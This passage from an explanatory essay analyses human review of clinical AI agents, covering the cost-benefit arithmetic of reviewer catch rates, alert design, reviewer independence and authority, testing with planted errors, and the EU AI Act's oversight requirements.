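Without review, the clinical agent in the invented example has an expected loss of about 1,400 per action. A reviewer who catches 80% of its errors reduces this to about 280, and one who catches 30% reduces it to about 980. A review costs 50, so both reviewers are worth paying for. Even a reviewer who caught only 4% of the errors would save slightly more than the review costs.

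Passing a cost test is therefore weak evidence that an action is safe. With a catch rate of 30%, 1,000 actions would still cause an average loss of 980,000, mostly to patients. To reduce the expected loss per action to the coding agent's 35, a reviewer would have to catch about 97.5% of the errors, far more than any of the clinicians in the studies caught.

Even these figures assume that the reviewer is as likely to catch a hidden error as an obvious one. A reviewer is valuable only if she catches errors that nobody else would have caught in time. In the example, someone would notice and undo 30% of errors in time without any review. If a reviewer with a 30% catch rate stops exactly those errors, the others still cause their full loss, and the expected loss stays at about 1,400. Her review then saves less than 2 per action and costs 50.

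### Raising the catch rate

Reviewers respond better to a few relevant alerts than to many doubtful ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 prescriptions are wrong. A sensitive tool flags nine of them along with 90 correct prescriptions, while a stricter tool flags seven wrong and seven correct. If doctors act on 30% of the sensitive tool's valid warnings and 80% of the stricter tool's, they stop about three errors with the first and between five and six with the second. Penda had a similar problem when AI Consult gave too many red alerts about missing details in patients' histories, so Penda relaxed the threshold.

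The alert also has to arrive while the clinician can still change her mind. Penda first considered checking decisions when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but in testing, clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient by then and found it awkward to retract. Reviewers also need enough time. A doctor who has to approve 200 renewals in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each if she takes no breaks.

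A reviewer with independent evidence can find errors that don't show in the AI's summary. In Utah, doctors judged renewals from the information the AI had collected, so they could miss what it missed. Access to hospital records would help more than a longer explanation from the AI. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong answers, and people defer more when an answer is harder to check.

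Another way to keep the reviewer's judgement independent is to have her form a view before she sees the AI's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested a system with 70 clinicians in which the clinician and the AI each assessed the case before the AI combined the two assessments. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers at two Nigerian clinics drafted a care plan before receiving the AI's feedback. They then changed their prescribing for more than half of the patients, so writing their own plan first didn't stop them from considering advice. Forming a view first takes longer, however, and a hospital that bought an agent to save doctors' time may not want them to do each task themselves as well.

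Finally, the reviewer needs the power to stop the action. The software has to hold a prescription until she approves it, and she must be able to refuse without being punished for working slowly. The plaintiffs in the nH Predict lawsuit allege that care coordinators risked dismissal if they departed from the tool's forecasts. If so, the coordinators could have recognised a bad forecast and followed it anyway.

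A hospital can measure its catch rate by adding known errors to the reviewers' queue and making sure none can reach a patient. If reviewers stop 24 of 30 planted errors, the estimated rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 61% to 92%. The planted errors should resemble the AI's real mistakes, including plausible ones, because a test with absurd doses would overstate the catch rate.

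### What EU law asks of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include deciding who qualifies for public healthcare services and sorting emergency patients by urgency. The safeguards have to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

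- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 adds that organisations using such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

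These duties cover much of what helps a reviewer catch errors, including the power to stop the system. Awareness of automation bias is the weak point, since the doctors in the Pakistani trial had 20 hours of AI training and still did worse when the advice was wrong. Article 14 also sets no minimum catch rate, so a developer could provide a clear display and a stop button without anyone knowing how many errors reviewers miss. The strictest reading of "effectively" would require evidence that reviewers catch enough errors.

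The requirements do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, and a year later for AI in products already subject to EU safety rules. An amending law has postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. In most cases, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The Act has no equivalent rule for prescriptions.
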